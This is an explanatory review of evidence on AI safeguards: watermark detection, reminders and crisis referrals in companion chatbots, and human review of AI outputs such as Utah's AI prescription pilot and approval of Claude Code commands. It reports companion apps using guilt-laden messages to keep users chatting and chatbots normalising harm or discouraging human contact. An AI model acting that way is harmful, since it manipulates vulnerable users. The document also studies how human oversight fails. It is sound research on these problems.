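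A second kind of false accusation can happen even when the detector correctly finds a watermark. Anthropic's watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A translation carries the full watermark because Claude chose every word, while correcting a few commas leaves almost no signal because nearly all the words are still the author's. A student who writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it into English could get the same result as one who asked Claude to write it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the same concern about press offices that write their own announcements and use Claude to tidy or translate them.

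This burden probably falls most heavily on people working in a second language, which was one of OpenAI's reasons for withholding its watermark. They may also find an accusation hard to contest. Nemecek and colleagues point out that the company that made the watermark calibrates the detector and decides who may use it, so an accused person cannot independently test the result.

In universities, AI use is also becoming weaker evidence of cheating. *Does 'AI‑watermarking' mean the party is over for cheating students?* (Bassett, 2026) cites a 2026 British survey in which 94% of undergraduates said they used AI in their assessments. Teachers presumably allow or encourage many of those uses. If most essays carried a watermark, teachers could not use it to identify which students had broken the rules, and students who saw their classmates' watermarked essays pass without comment would have little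 reason to worry about their own.

Bassett, who oversees academic integrity at Charles Sturt University in Australia, warns that watermarks and detectors can give teachers a false sense of security. He describes the higher education regulator's advice, which includes setting at least one secure task in every subject. In a secure task, such as an oral presentation or supervised work in class, staff can confirm who is doing the work. These tasks take more of teachers' time and are harder to arrange for online students, but they make cheating difficult whether or not students fear a detector.

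## Do reminders and crisis messages protect users in distress?

Reminders and crisis messages have to work on people who may be lonely, exhausted or suicidal. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That would be 1.2 million of the about 800 million people who use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many of them later contacted a helpline, or how they fared.

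Lawmakers and companies have turned to three measures. A not-human reminder tells users they are talking to a machine, a break prompt suggests they stop for a while, and a crisis referral gives them the number of a helpline such as 988, the US suicide and crisis line.

### What New York and California require

New York and California require some of these measures for companion chatbots, which can keep up a human-like relationship over many conversations. New York's rules are in *§ 1702. Notifications* and *§ 1701. Prohibitions and requirements* (both New York State Senate, 2025), and California's are in SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025).

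| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 5 November 2025 | January 2026 |
| Not-human reminder | For all users, at the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours | For any user, if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human; for known minors, always, and again at least every three hours |
| Break prompt | None | For known minors, at least every three hours |
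| Crisis referral | When the system detects signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | When a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Enforcement | The Attorney General can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

The figure for New York's penalties comes from the law firm Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. California considered going further. According to the California Assembly's analysis *SB 243*, an earlier version would have required companies to remind all users every three hours and to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals. The second requirement would have changed the product instead of asking users to resist it, but it was not in the final law.

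The three-hour interval also limits what the reminders can do. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night never reaches it, and a crisis can begin and end within one short conversation.

### Reminding people that a chatbot is not human

The case for reminders starts from harm to users. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis of a bill to strengthen SB 243, describes a 17-year-old who began cutting himself and withdrew from his family while talking to chatbots, one of which had raised the idea of self-harm. It also quotes a group supporting the bill as arguing that immersive conversations become hard to distinguish from human ones, and cites research linking heavy ChatGPT use to loneliness and emotional dependence. New York's governor, in an announcement reprinted by Flack Broadcasting as *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for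 AI Companions Operating in New York State*, presented the reminders as a way to interrupt extended use.

The lawmakers reason that a reminder makes the companion seem less human, which weakens the user's attachment and makes harm less likely. A trial of Replika, a popular companion chatbot, gives some indirect support. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers randomly assigned people to either chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which summarises the results for the 183 participants, Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, but people who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with other people.

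Nobody in the trial received a reminder. Making Replika seem less human might have reduced those effects, but that would have helped users only if the effects were harmful. The researchers also did not control how human Replika seemed to each person, so something else about those users could explain the link.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media respectively, argue that reminders may be useless or even harmful. They made the case in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026, in what UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes as an opinion paper. It reports no experiment on reminders. In the university's summary and an interview by Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, they draw on several kinds of evidence:

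- In several studies, people with strong attachments to chatbots already knew that they were not human.
- People often confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so will not judge or gossip about them. Decades of research show that confiding strengthens attachment.
- Some users who get comfort from a chatbot are also sad that it is artificial, which researchers call a "bittersweet paradox".
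- A young person who died by suicide had written in a final message of wanting to join the chatbot in its reality.

The first point is the strongest, because a reminder can't correct a mistake that users are not making. It also fits Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, in which a plain "this is AI" banner had no detectable effect. The last point is the most alarming but has the least evidence. Campos-Castillo also mentions two teenagers who had written about "shifting" to another reality before they died, but acknowledges that outside stress and mental illness may have led to both their interest in shifting and their use of chatbots.

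The claim that reminders do nothing is in some tension with the claim that they do harm. If users already know that a chatbot isn't human, a reminder can hurt them only because thinking about it at that moment changes how they feel. If it can change how they feel, it might also loosen their attachment, as lawmakers hope. Which effect is larger probably depends on the person and the conversation. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo suggest that a reminder may do more harm when someone has come to the chatbot because they feel alone than in a less emotional conversation.

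The wording of a reminder could also matter. Higley's interview describes New York's law as requiring companions to add that they are "unable to feel human emotion", which might hurt users more than a plain notice. The statute requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human, so companies can comply with gentler wording.

### Prompts to take a break

A break prompt helps only if it gets people to stop using the chatbot and what they do next is better for them than continuing. It doesn't need to change how they see the chatbot.

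The most relevant recent trial is about social media. Researchers at Stanford and two other universities showed 1,012 people aged 13 to 29 a series of messages, formatted as if they appeared on Instagram (Stanford University's *Warning labels could curb young people's social media use* (2026)). Most warned that social media harms health, for example by causing sleep problems. One suggested a screen-time break, much like a message TikTok uses, and a control message was about seat belts. Participants rated how much each message discouraged them from wanting to use social media.

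Study participants rated every warning above the seat-belt message, by between 0.32 and 0.62 points on average, according to HealthDay's *Social Media Warnings Could Discourage Use Among Teens, Young Adults*. The prompt to take a break scored lower than all the health warnings except those about addiction. But a seat-belt message gives no reason to avoid Instagram, so scoring higher than it shows little. The ratings are also a surrogate for social media use, which the study didn't measure, and the researchers say the next step is to test whether the warnings reduce it. Anna Grummon, who led the study, adds that warnings on cigarettes and alcohol stay on the product, while social media warnings are essentially pop-ups, which may work differently.

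Studies of screen-time tools are closer to actual behaviour. *Digital nudging techniques for behaviour change in lifestyle medicine* (2026), a research review, found that reminders and small obstacles helped reduce excessive screen use. But some users found them annoying and complied less, and people risked ignoring signals such as vibrations over time. These tools mostly served people trying to change a habit, which someone who depends on a chatbot for comfort may not want to do.

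A companion app's own messages can also counteract its break prompts. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used emotionally manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt, when users said goodbye. These messages kept people talking longer. A company could therefore show a teenager a break prompt every three hours, as California's law requires, while its chatbot sends messages urging them to stay.

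Stopping is not always good for a distressed user either. Ajmani and colleagues cite research that suicide attempts peak between midnight and 3 a.m., when friends and therapists are hardest to reach. A break prompt might help a teenager get some sleep, but it might also leave someone alone at the worst time. A trial that measured only minutes of use would count both outcomes as successes.

### Whether chatbots give the referral

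A crisis referral has a more direct purpose than the other two measures because it points people to trained help. Testing whether a chatbot gives one is easy, and chatbots now do very well. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (2025) found that only three of seven chatbots gave a specific emergency number. By September 2026, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) had found referrals in the first reply in 99.7% of 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots.

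Nepal and colleagues then had the simulated user refuse the referral up to ten times, or until the chatbot stopped recommending outside help. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten. In all five cases where the researchers tested two versions of a chatbot, the newer version stopped sooner. Chatbots that stopped sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's support.

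It isn't clear that repeating the referral is better. The Claude models rarely repeated it but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating it but asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the user changed the subject. The researchers tested the models through a programming interface, and the consumer apps could behave differently because they may add their own safety features. The users were scripts, so the audit can't show which approach would lead a real person to get help.

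From July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots issued, but not how many people followed them. The number of referrals could rise because more users are in distress, because the company has more users, or because its software reacts to harmless remarks more often.

### Whether people follow it

The little evidence on what chatbot users do after a referral is discouraging. Ajmani and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot kept suggesting it. One person found the repeated suggestion frustrating and went to sleep. But 60% did something else that clinicians recommend: 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to someone they knew.

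These accounts can't show that referrals never work. The participants were volunteers, mostly satisfied with the AI, and only four said they turned to it because of active suicidal thoughts. Many people in crisis don't call a helpline. In *Mental health crises and help seeking among US adults in 2024*, 72.6% of adults who had been through a crisis sought help, and 17.5% of those who sought help contacted 988, or about one in eight of everyone in crisis.

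*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. About 89% said that a chatbot had suggested professional or crisis support, and nearly all of them approved of the suggestion. The suggestion had no detectable link with contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). Respondents to whom a chatbot had suggested turning to a friend, relative or peer had twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.49).

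Neither result establishes cause. Chatbots may be more likely to refer people who are in a worse state and less able to seek help, which would hide a real benefit. They may also be more likely to suggest a friend to users who have mentioned one, and those users have someone to call. But the difference is plausible given why participants used AI. The most common reason was that they did not want to burden or worry another person, and a phone number does little to address that fear. Fewer than a third said that professional help was unaffordable or not available soon enough.

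About one in five participants was afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and had nobody to watch him if a hospital admitted her. The people at greatest risk were also the least keen on being referred to crisis resources or a human. When participants ranked possible replies to a suicidal message, those with no suicidal thoughts in the past year clearly preferred these referrals to further conversation with the chatbot, while those with two or more signs of high risk had almost no preference.

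Search engines have displayed helpline notices for longer than chatbots have. Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, analysed ten months of searches on Bing and Google and found no link between seeing a notice and later searches about suicide. Later searches are also an indirect measure of whether notices protect people, since someone could call the helpline and still search again the next day.

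### A minute of conversation about the obstacles

Two randomised trials suggest that the way a service presents a referral makes a large difference. Both involved Koko, an online peer-support service. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, studied 1,580 users whose posts Koko's software and moderators had classified as signs of a crisis. The trial worked as follows:

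1. Everyone saw a list of crisis services.
2. Koko asked a randomly chosen group how likely they were to use the list. Only 21.8% said "very likely".
3. The others in that group chose from a menu of common worries and read a short answer to each. People who feared that a helpline would send the police, for instance, learned that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.
4. Several hours later, Koko asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services.

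Reported use was 23% higher in the group that received the extra exchange. *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023) describes the later trial, in which social media users received either the 988 number or a one-minute enhanced response. Of those who got only the number, 38.64% said they had used the help on offer, compared with 78.02% of those who got the enhanced response. The enhanced-response group also felt less hopeless ten minutes later.

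The results have weaknesses. Only 41.3% of people in the first trial answered the follow-up question, and those who did not were slightly more likely to be at high risk. Use was self-reported in both trials, and one of Koko's founders was an author of both papers. Every participant received some kind of referral, so the trials measured only the effect of adding the extra exchange and did not compare a referral with none.

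Still, this is the best available evidence on how to get people to follow a referral, and chatbots mostly don't apply it. Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots asked what was stopping the user in only 2.0% of 8,818 replies urging a reluctant user to seek outside help. A language model could presumably discuss those obstacles more flexibly than Koko's menu allowed.

### What happens after the call

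Referring someone to a helpline protects them only if the helpline is effective. Ajmani and colleagues cite research showing that helplines reduce callers' immediate risk, but there is much less evidence on longer-term effects. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (2020), a systematic review, found two randomised trials, only one of which measured effects beyond the call itself. Such trials are rare partly because it would be unethical to leave a random half of suicidal callers unanswered.

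Most other studies follow callers over time. In one that the review describes, interviewers phoned 654 people about two weeks after a helpline had referred them to health care. About 42% had followed the referral. The rate was 76.7% among those already in treatment but only 26.1% among those who were not, the group that most needed a route into care. *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking* (2023) reports similar results for a German chat service for young people, staffed by human counsellors. Of the users surveyed, 48.6% said they had contacted the service or person their counsellor recommended. A chatbot that displays a phone number is unlikely to do better than trained people, whose referrals were followed about half the time.

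Some people avoid helplines because they doubt that calling would help. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (2024), 49 of 74 participants gave this as a reason not to use one. The 25 who had called before gave the experience an average rating of 1.12 out of 5, though the study recruited people at risk of suicide and so probably missed many callers who had recovered. A chatbot that repeats the helpline number will not persuade people who doubt that calling would help.

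The best argument for referrals is their scale. If they led just one in 1,000 of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's weekly estimate to call a crisis line, that would be 1,200 extra calls a week. Surveys of 53 or 202 people are too small to detect such an effect. Showing the number takes almost no effort, and some users may not know that it exists. These are good reasons to keep referrals, but they don't show that a person who has received one is safe.

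### When a chatbot breaks off the conversation

Some systems give a referral and also decline to continue the conversation. Ni and Yang (2025) suggest in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* that this can itself hurt a distressed user, an effect they call "abrupt refusal secondary harm". Someone who has finally confided in a chatbot may experience a sudden scripted message as rejection, feel ashamed, and become less willing to seek help from anyone.

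Ni and Yang suggest that abrupt safety warnings can harm users in distress, which they present as an untested hypothesis. Their main example is an anonymous social media post by a user who felt deeply understood by a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted the conversation, and who then felt distressed and isolated. The rest of their argument is an analogy with psychotherapy, where ethical rules forbid therapists to abandon a client without a transition. The analogy is imperfect because a chatbot is not a therapist and the user can start a new conversation at once. But some participants in Ajmani and colleagues' study said that being sent to a helpline made them feel dismissed.

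Ni and Yang propose a gentler alternative to abrupt refusal. The chatbot would acknowledge the person's feelings, explain that its rules limit what it can discuss, and offer a choice of next steps, such as a calming exercise or help writing a message to someone they trust. It would then help them plan how to reach out. Nobody appears to have tested whether this leaves people safer than an abrupt refusal does.

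Continuing the conversation also has risks. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 54.0% of participants said a chatbot had at least once encouraged or normalised something harmful, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an unfounded belief. Among those with recent active suicidal thoughts, the figure was 66.7%. A refusal that feels cold may still be safer than a warm conversation that does any of these things, so a fair test of Ni and Yang's hypothesis would have to follow both the users who keep talking and those the chatbot turns away.

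## Does a human reviewer catch the AI's mistakes?

A helpline referral works only if the user contacts a trained person. Human review makes a trained person part of the process, as when a doctor approves a prescription written by an AI system or a programmer approves a command before the system runs it. Reviewers should catch more errors than chatbot users who see a disclaimer, because checking is their job and many of them know the subject.

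### What the rules expect of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The aim is to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

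The Act will require companies to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or more than it deserves. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that the Act, by focusing on the companies that provide AI systems, does not adequately address design and context as causes of this bias. Awareness may not help much anyway, because an official who knows about the bias but has three minutes per case may still have no time to do anything but approve.

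Utah is trying a different approach, in which physicians check everything at first and less as the AI proves itself. As Bruce reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), the state has approved an AI system from the company Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone, and the system chooses from a set of preapproved treatments. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's description of three stages:

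1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case involving a side effect or an escalation.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives different intervals, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. To move to the next stage, the company must get written approval from the state and meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

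### Noticing, correcting and improving on the AI

The belief that reviewers catch errors combines three claims. The first is that reviewers notice the errors. The second is that they correct them, which requires knowing the right answer and having the authority to overrule the system. The third is that the reviewer and the system together do better than either would alone.

The last claim can fail even when the other two hold, because reviewers may also overrule the system when it is right. Suppose a system makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases. A reviewer corrects five of them but wrongly changes 1% of the 990 correct outputs, which adds about 10 new errors. The total is then about 15 errors, compared with 10 without review.

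Utah's target of 95% agreement does not test any of these claims. If the AI got 10 of the first 100 prescriptions wrong and the physicians noticed half of the mistakes, they would disagree with five prescriptions, and the system would pass. Less attentive physicians would make the target easier to meet. Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases, according to ASCO AI in Oncology, but this figure has the same problem. Agreement would be much better evidence if the clinicians had chosen a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

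### How often people approve an AI agent's requests

Software offers more direct evidence on whether reviewers notice errors. In manual mode, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code asks for permission before running commands on a user's computer. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most commands are probably safe, and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them, so that figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but weren't told which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

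The testers stopped dangerous commands 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of them early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit could explain that decline, though people who reach 50 requests may also be the ones who approve quickly from the start.

One reason to treat these figures with caution is that Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it used them to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check. Another is that the testers worked in an artificial environment, where a dangerous command could not destroy anything of theirs. Programmers might look harder at a command that could delete their own work. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, and the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous.

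Usage data also suggest that many people find the frequent permission requests a nuisance, which gives them a reason to turn them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off altogether.

The same users behave differently when Claude Code shows them a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. Some of those rejections must come from a change of mind or personal taste rather than an error in the plan. But users can judge a plan because they know what they want, while a single command may be hard to understand and arrives in the middle of other work. Anthropic did not plant errors in the plans, so it is unclear how many bad ones users accept.

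### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Automation bias is sometimes reasonable. Someone who has checked 300 outputs and found them all correct has good evidence that the next one will be correct too. Checking it properly takes as much effort as before but is less likely to find an error, so people tend to check less closely. They also get less practice at recognising the system's mistakes. If nobody tells them about the errors they missed, approving quickly will seem safe to them.

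Suppose a system makes 10 errors in every 1,000 cases and reviewers catch half of them, so five pass. The developer then improves the system so that it makes only two errors per 1,000 cases. If reviewers still catch half, one error will pass. If they have become used to correct outputs and catch only a tenth, 1.8 will pass on average.

The results are still better than before, but only because the system improved. The reviewers used to prevent five errors per 1,000 cases and now prevent 0.2, so they have to check 5,000 outputs to stop one error. At two minutes each, that takes about 167 hours.

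Falling attention can also cancel an improvement completely. If reviewers catch half of 10 errors per 1,000, five get through. If the developer then halves the error rate and the reviewers respond by no longer catching any, five still get through. A company that had counted on the old catch rate would expect 2.5.

These catch rates are invented. Anthropic's experiment suggests that attention can fall over a single session, but Anthropic did not vary how common the dangerous commands were, so the experiment can't show how quickly attention falls as errors become rarer.

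### When a reviewer improves the result

The broadest evidence on whether people and AI do better together predates today's models. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is close to what a reviewer does.

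The table shows the average effects as Hedges' g. Like the Cohen's d used for the sycophancy warnings, it expresses a difference in units of standard deviation.

| Comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
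| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. As a safeguard, human review should be compared with the AI working without a reviewer. When the AI was better than the person, adding the person made the results worse.

In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, adding people to an AI increased mistakes on one task and reduced them on another. Participants used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI were right 69% of the time, which is four more mistakes per 100 reviews than the AI made alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people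 with the AI were right 90% of the time, which is 17 fewer mistakes per 100 pictures than the AI made alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, reviewers help most when they know more than the system, and may make its results worse when they know less. A dermatologist would be useful for checking a weak system, for example, but a generalist might not help a very good one. Designers often add explanations of the AI's answers or information about its confidence to help people oversee a system, but neither significantly changed the results.

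The type of task mattered too. Human-AI combinations did worse when the task was to choose between fixed options (−0.27), as a reviewer does when approving or rejecting an output. They may have done better when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image (+0.19, with an interval that includes zero).

Results varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. Most experiments also measured something like overall accuracy, which counts all mistakes equally. By that measure, a reviewer who prevents one fatal overdose but introduces four trivial errors lowers accuracy, despite being well worth having.

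Newer models probably outperform people on more tasks, which would make the unfavourable case more common. In Zhang and colleagues' biology trial, models often did better alone than the novices using them. But those novices were not reviewing someone else's answers, and an expert reviewer might have done better.

Research on medical diagnosis is more encouraging. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI systems made for over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone, because people and AI made different kinds of mistakes, which tended to cancel out.

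Review differs from pooling diagnoses because a reviewer usually sees the AI's answer first and may adopt its mistake. Suppose an AI misdiagnoses 10 of 100 patients, a doctor misdiagnoses 20, and their mistakes are unrelated. If each makes a diagnosis separately, on average they will both be wrong about two patients. They will disagree about at least 26 others, and somebody has to settle those cases. If the doctor instead reads the AI's diagnosis and always accepts it, all 10 of the AI's mistakes get through.

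### Asking reviewers to commit first

Requiring reviewers to record their own answer before they see the AI's can help preserve their independence. Designers call such measures cognitive forcing functions because they force people to think before proceeding. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. They also describe an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which making people consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. People found the most effective measures the most frustrating.

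People may abandon a correct answer even after committing to it. Participants in Bo and colleagues' disclaimer experiment also answered first, yet they often followed wrong advice.

Ghosh and colleagues tested a milder approach, in which people had to reflect on an AI's work after seeing it. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. For each task, participants saw the AI's plan and the draft based on it, and rated how ready the work was. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Participants then received one of four treatments:

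- The assumptions group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan.
- The what-if group had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed.
- A third group answered both questions.
- The control group simply clicked a button to proceed.

Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it, which the researchers checked for whether it identified the error.

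People in the assumptions group accepted flawed work least often and people in the what-if group accepted it most often, a statistically significant difference. But no prompt differed significantly from the control group on this measure, so the experiment doesn't show that any of the prompts worked better than the control group's button.

A second analysis makes the result even less certain. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions question was associated with lower odds of accurate feedback than the control condition (odds ratio 0.45). The data therefore don't fully support the paper's recommendation of this question. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, which is another reason not to choose safeguards based on users' preferences.

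Forcing people to think also takes time. A radiologist who reads every scan before seeing the AI's opinion does as much work as one with no AI. That may be right for cancer screening, but a programmer could not reasonably write out 200 commands to compare with Claude's.

### Can a rule for human review make things worse?

Governments were using algorithms to advise judges and welfare officials long before today's chatbots, often on the condition that a person made the final decision. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents with rules or guidance on such oversight and argued that these policies have two flaws.

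Policies that require human review of government algorithms have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them. The policies seldom cite evidence that people can, and those that discuss the evidence usually express doubts. Second, as a result, adding a reviewer can make it acceptable for a government to use an unreliable algorithm that it couldn't use alone, without making the algorithm reliable. This gives officials and the public a false sense of security. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the system can blame the employee who approved the decision.

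A reviewer who catches a tenth of an AI system's errors is better than no reviewer if everything else stays the same. But if the promise of review persuades an agency to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected, the reviewed system should be compared with not using the system at all. Suppose officials make 30 errors in 1,000 cases on their own. Their agency then adopts an algorithm that makes 50, but only because officials will check its decisions. If they catch a tenth of its errors and introduce no new ones, 45 remain, so the promise of review has led to 15 more errors than officials made on their own.

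It is hard to say how often agencies adopt an algorithm only because a person will check it, since Green studied policy documents and existing research, not agencies that had done so. He acknowledges that some algorithms predict more accurately than officials do, but he does not want governments to let algorithms decide alone. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable and present evidence that any planned human oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

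Defenders of human review can reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. A person who loses a benefit may want an official to hear their case and answer for the decision, and this can matter even if the official is no more accurate than the algorithm. But officials can answer for a decision only if they had enough time and information to reach a different one. Otherwise, as Green argues, naming them as responsible mostly protects the people who chose the system.

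Another reply is that reviewers should look at fewer cases. If their attention runs out after 50 routine requests, they should save it for the important ones. Even after its change to automated checks, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI in another Utah pilot, for renewing prescriptions, must pass a patient to a human clinician if it detects signs such as suicidality or a severe side effect. This approach depends on how cases are selected, and if the AI fails to recognise that a case is dangerous, the clinician may never see it.

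Critics of Utah's pilots object to any reduction in review. Before the acne pilot began, the consumer group Public Citizen warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (May 2026) that review in several pilots would become "episodic rather than continuous". The danger depends on what the review is for. Suppose the acne system eventually writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and gets 10 wrong. A 10% sample would include one of those mistakes on average. If physicians notice half of the mistakes in the sample, they will find about one every two months, after the patient already has the medicine.

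That sample is nearly useless for catching individual mistakes, although the separate review of side effects would find some of the ones it misses. The sample is much more useful for detecting that the system has gotten worse. If an update raised the number of wrong prescriptions from 10 to 100 a month, the sample would include about 10 of them, and even physicians who missed half would find five.

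The pilot's early stages are a weaker test than they seem. Even if one patient in 100 would have a serious reaction, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in the first 100 patients. Serious reactions to acne creams are presumably much rarer, and restricting the AI to preapproved treatments limits the harm whether or not a physician is paying attention. A state that used the same stages for heart drugs would need many more patients before it could safely relax its checks, and it would need to know how many wrong prescriptions its physicians miss.

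## Why do these beliefs stay untested, and what tests are feasible?

Utah could measure how often its physicians miss wrong prescriptions by planting deliberate errors. Nolla Health would occasionally add one to the cases awaiting review, record whether the physician caught it, and make sure it never reached a patient. With about 100 planted errors, the measured catch rate would usually be within ten percentage points of the true rate. Anthropic used much the same method when it showed programmers dangerous commands.

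Few safeguards have had even a simple test like this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence on managing AI's risks limited. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of what AI models can do as almost ubiquitous, but research on AI's effects on society as "greatly under-emphasized". Its more than 100 contributors come from 13 countries and include staff of AI companies and government institutes.

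The contributors want field tests that start small and expand gradually, as drug trials do, and they list trials of AI's effects on mental health among their priorities. To learn whether a particular warning protects anyone, researchers in these trials would also have to vary the warning.

The Singapore Consensus also discusses the choice between acting early and waiting for evidence, which the *International AI Safety Report* calls an "evidence dilemma". Testing measures while introducing them would ease this dilemma, but there are several obstacles to doing so.

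### Harms too rare for most trials

A trial can compare two groups only if enough people in them come to harm. Let p₁ be the share of users harmed without a safeguard and p₂ the share harmed with it. If both are small, the trial needs about this many people:

users per group = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the conventional choice to give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none. Detecting a fall from 1 case per 100,000 users to 0.5 would require 7.85 × 0.000015 ÷ 0.000005², or about 4.7 million users per group. On average, 47 people would come to harm in one group and 24 in the other.

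Two groups of that size would be about 1% of the 800 million people who use ChatGPT each week, but a small company has nowhere near that many users. Weaker safeguards need far larger trials, while common behaviours need far smaller ones:

| What the trial should detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| A harm falling from 1 to 0.9 per 100,000 users | 149 million |
| A harm falling from 1 to 0.5 per 100,000 users | 4.7 million |
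| The same halving, if all cases occur among the 0.15% of users at highest risk | 7,000 |
| Helpline calls rising from 10% to 12% of the people referred | 3,800 |
| A change of 0.15 standard deviations in a rating | 700 |

The last row shows the size Ibrahim and colleagues chose for their trial of sycophancy warnings. University researchers can afford a trial of that size, which is one reason there are many more experiments on opinions than on injuries.

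The third row shows the benefit of enrolling only users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show such signs in a given week. If all the harm occurred among them, their risk would be about one in 150, and a trial would need 14,000 people in total. A company with a million users would see about 1,500 such people a week and could enrol enough in ten weeks, or longer if the same people kept returning. However, harm also happens to people who show no signs, and this trial would not cover them.

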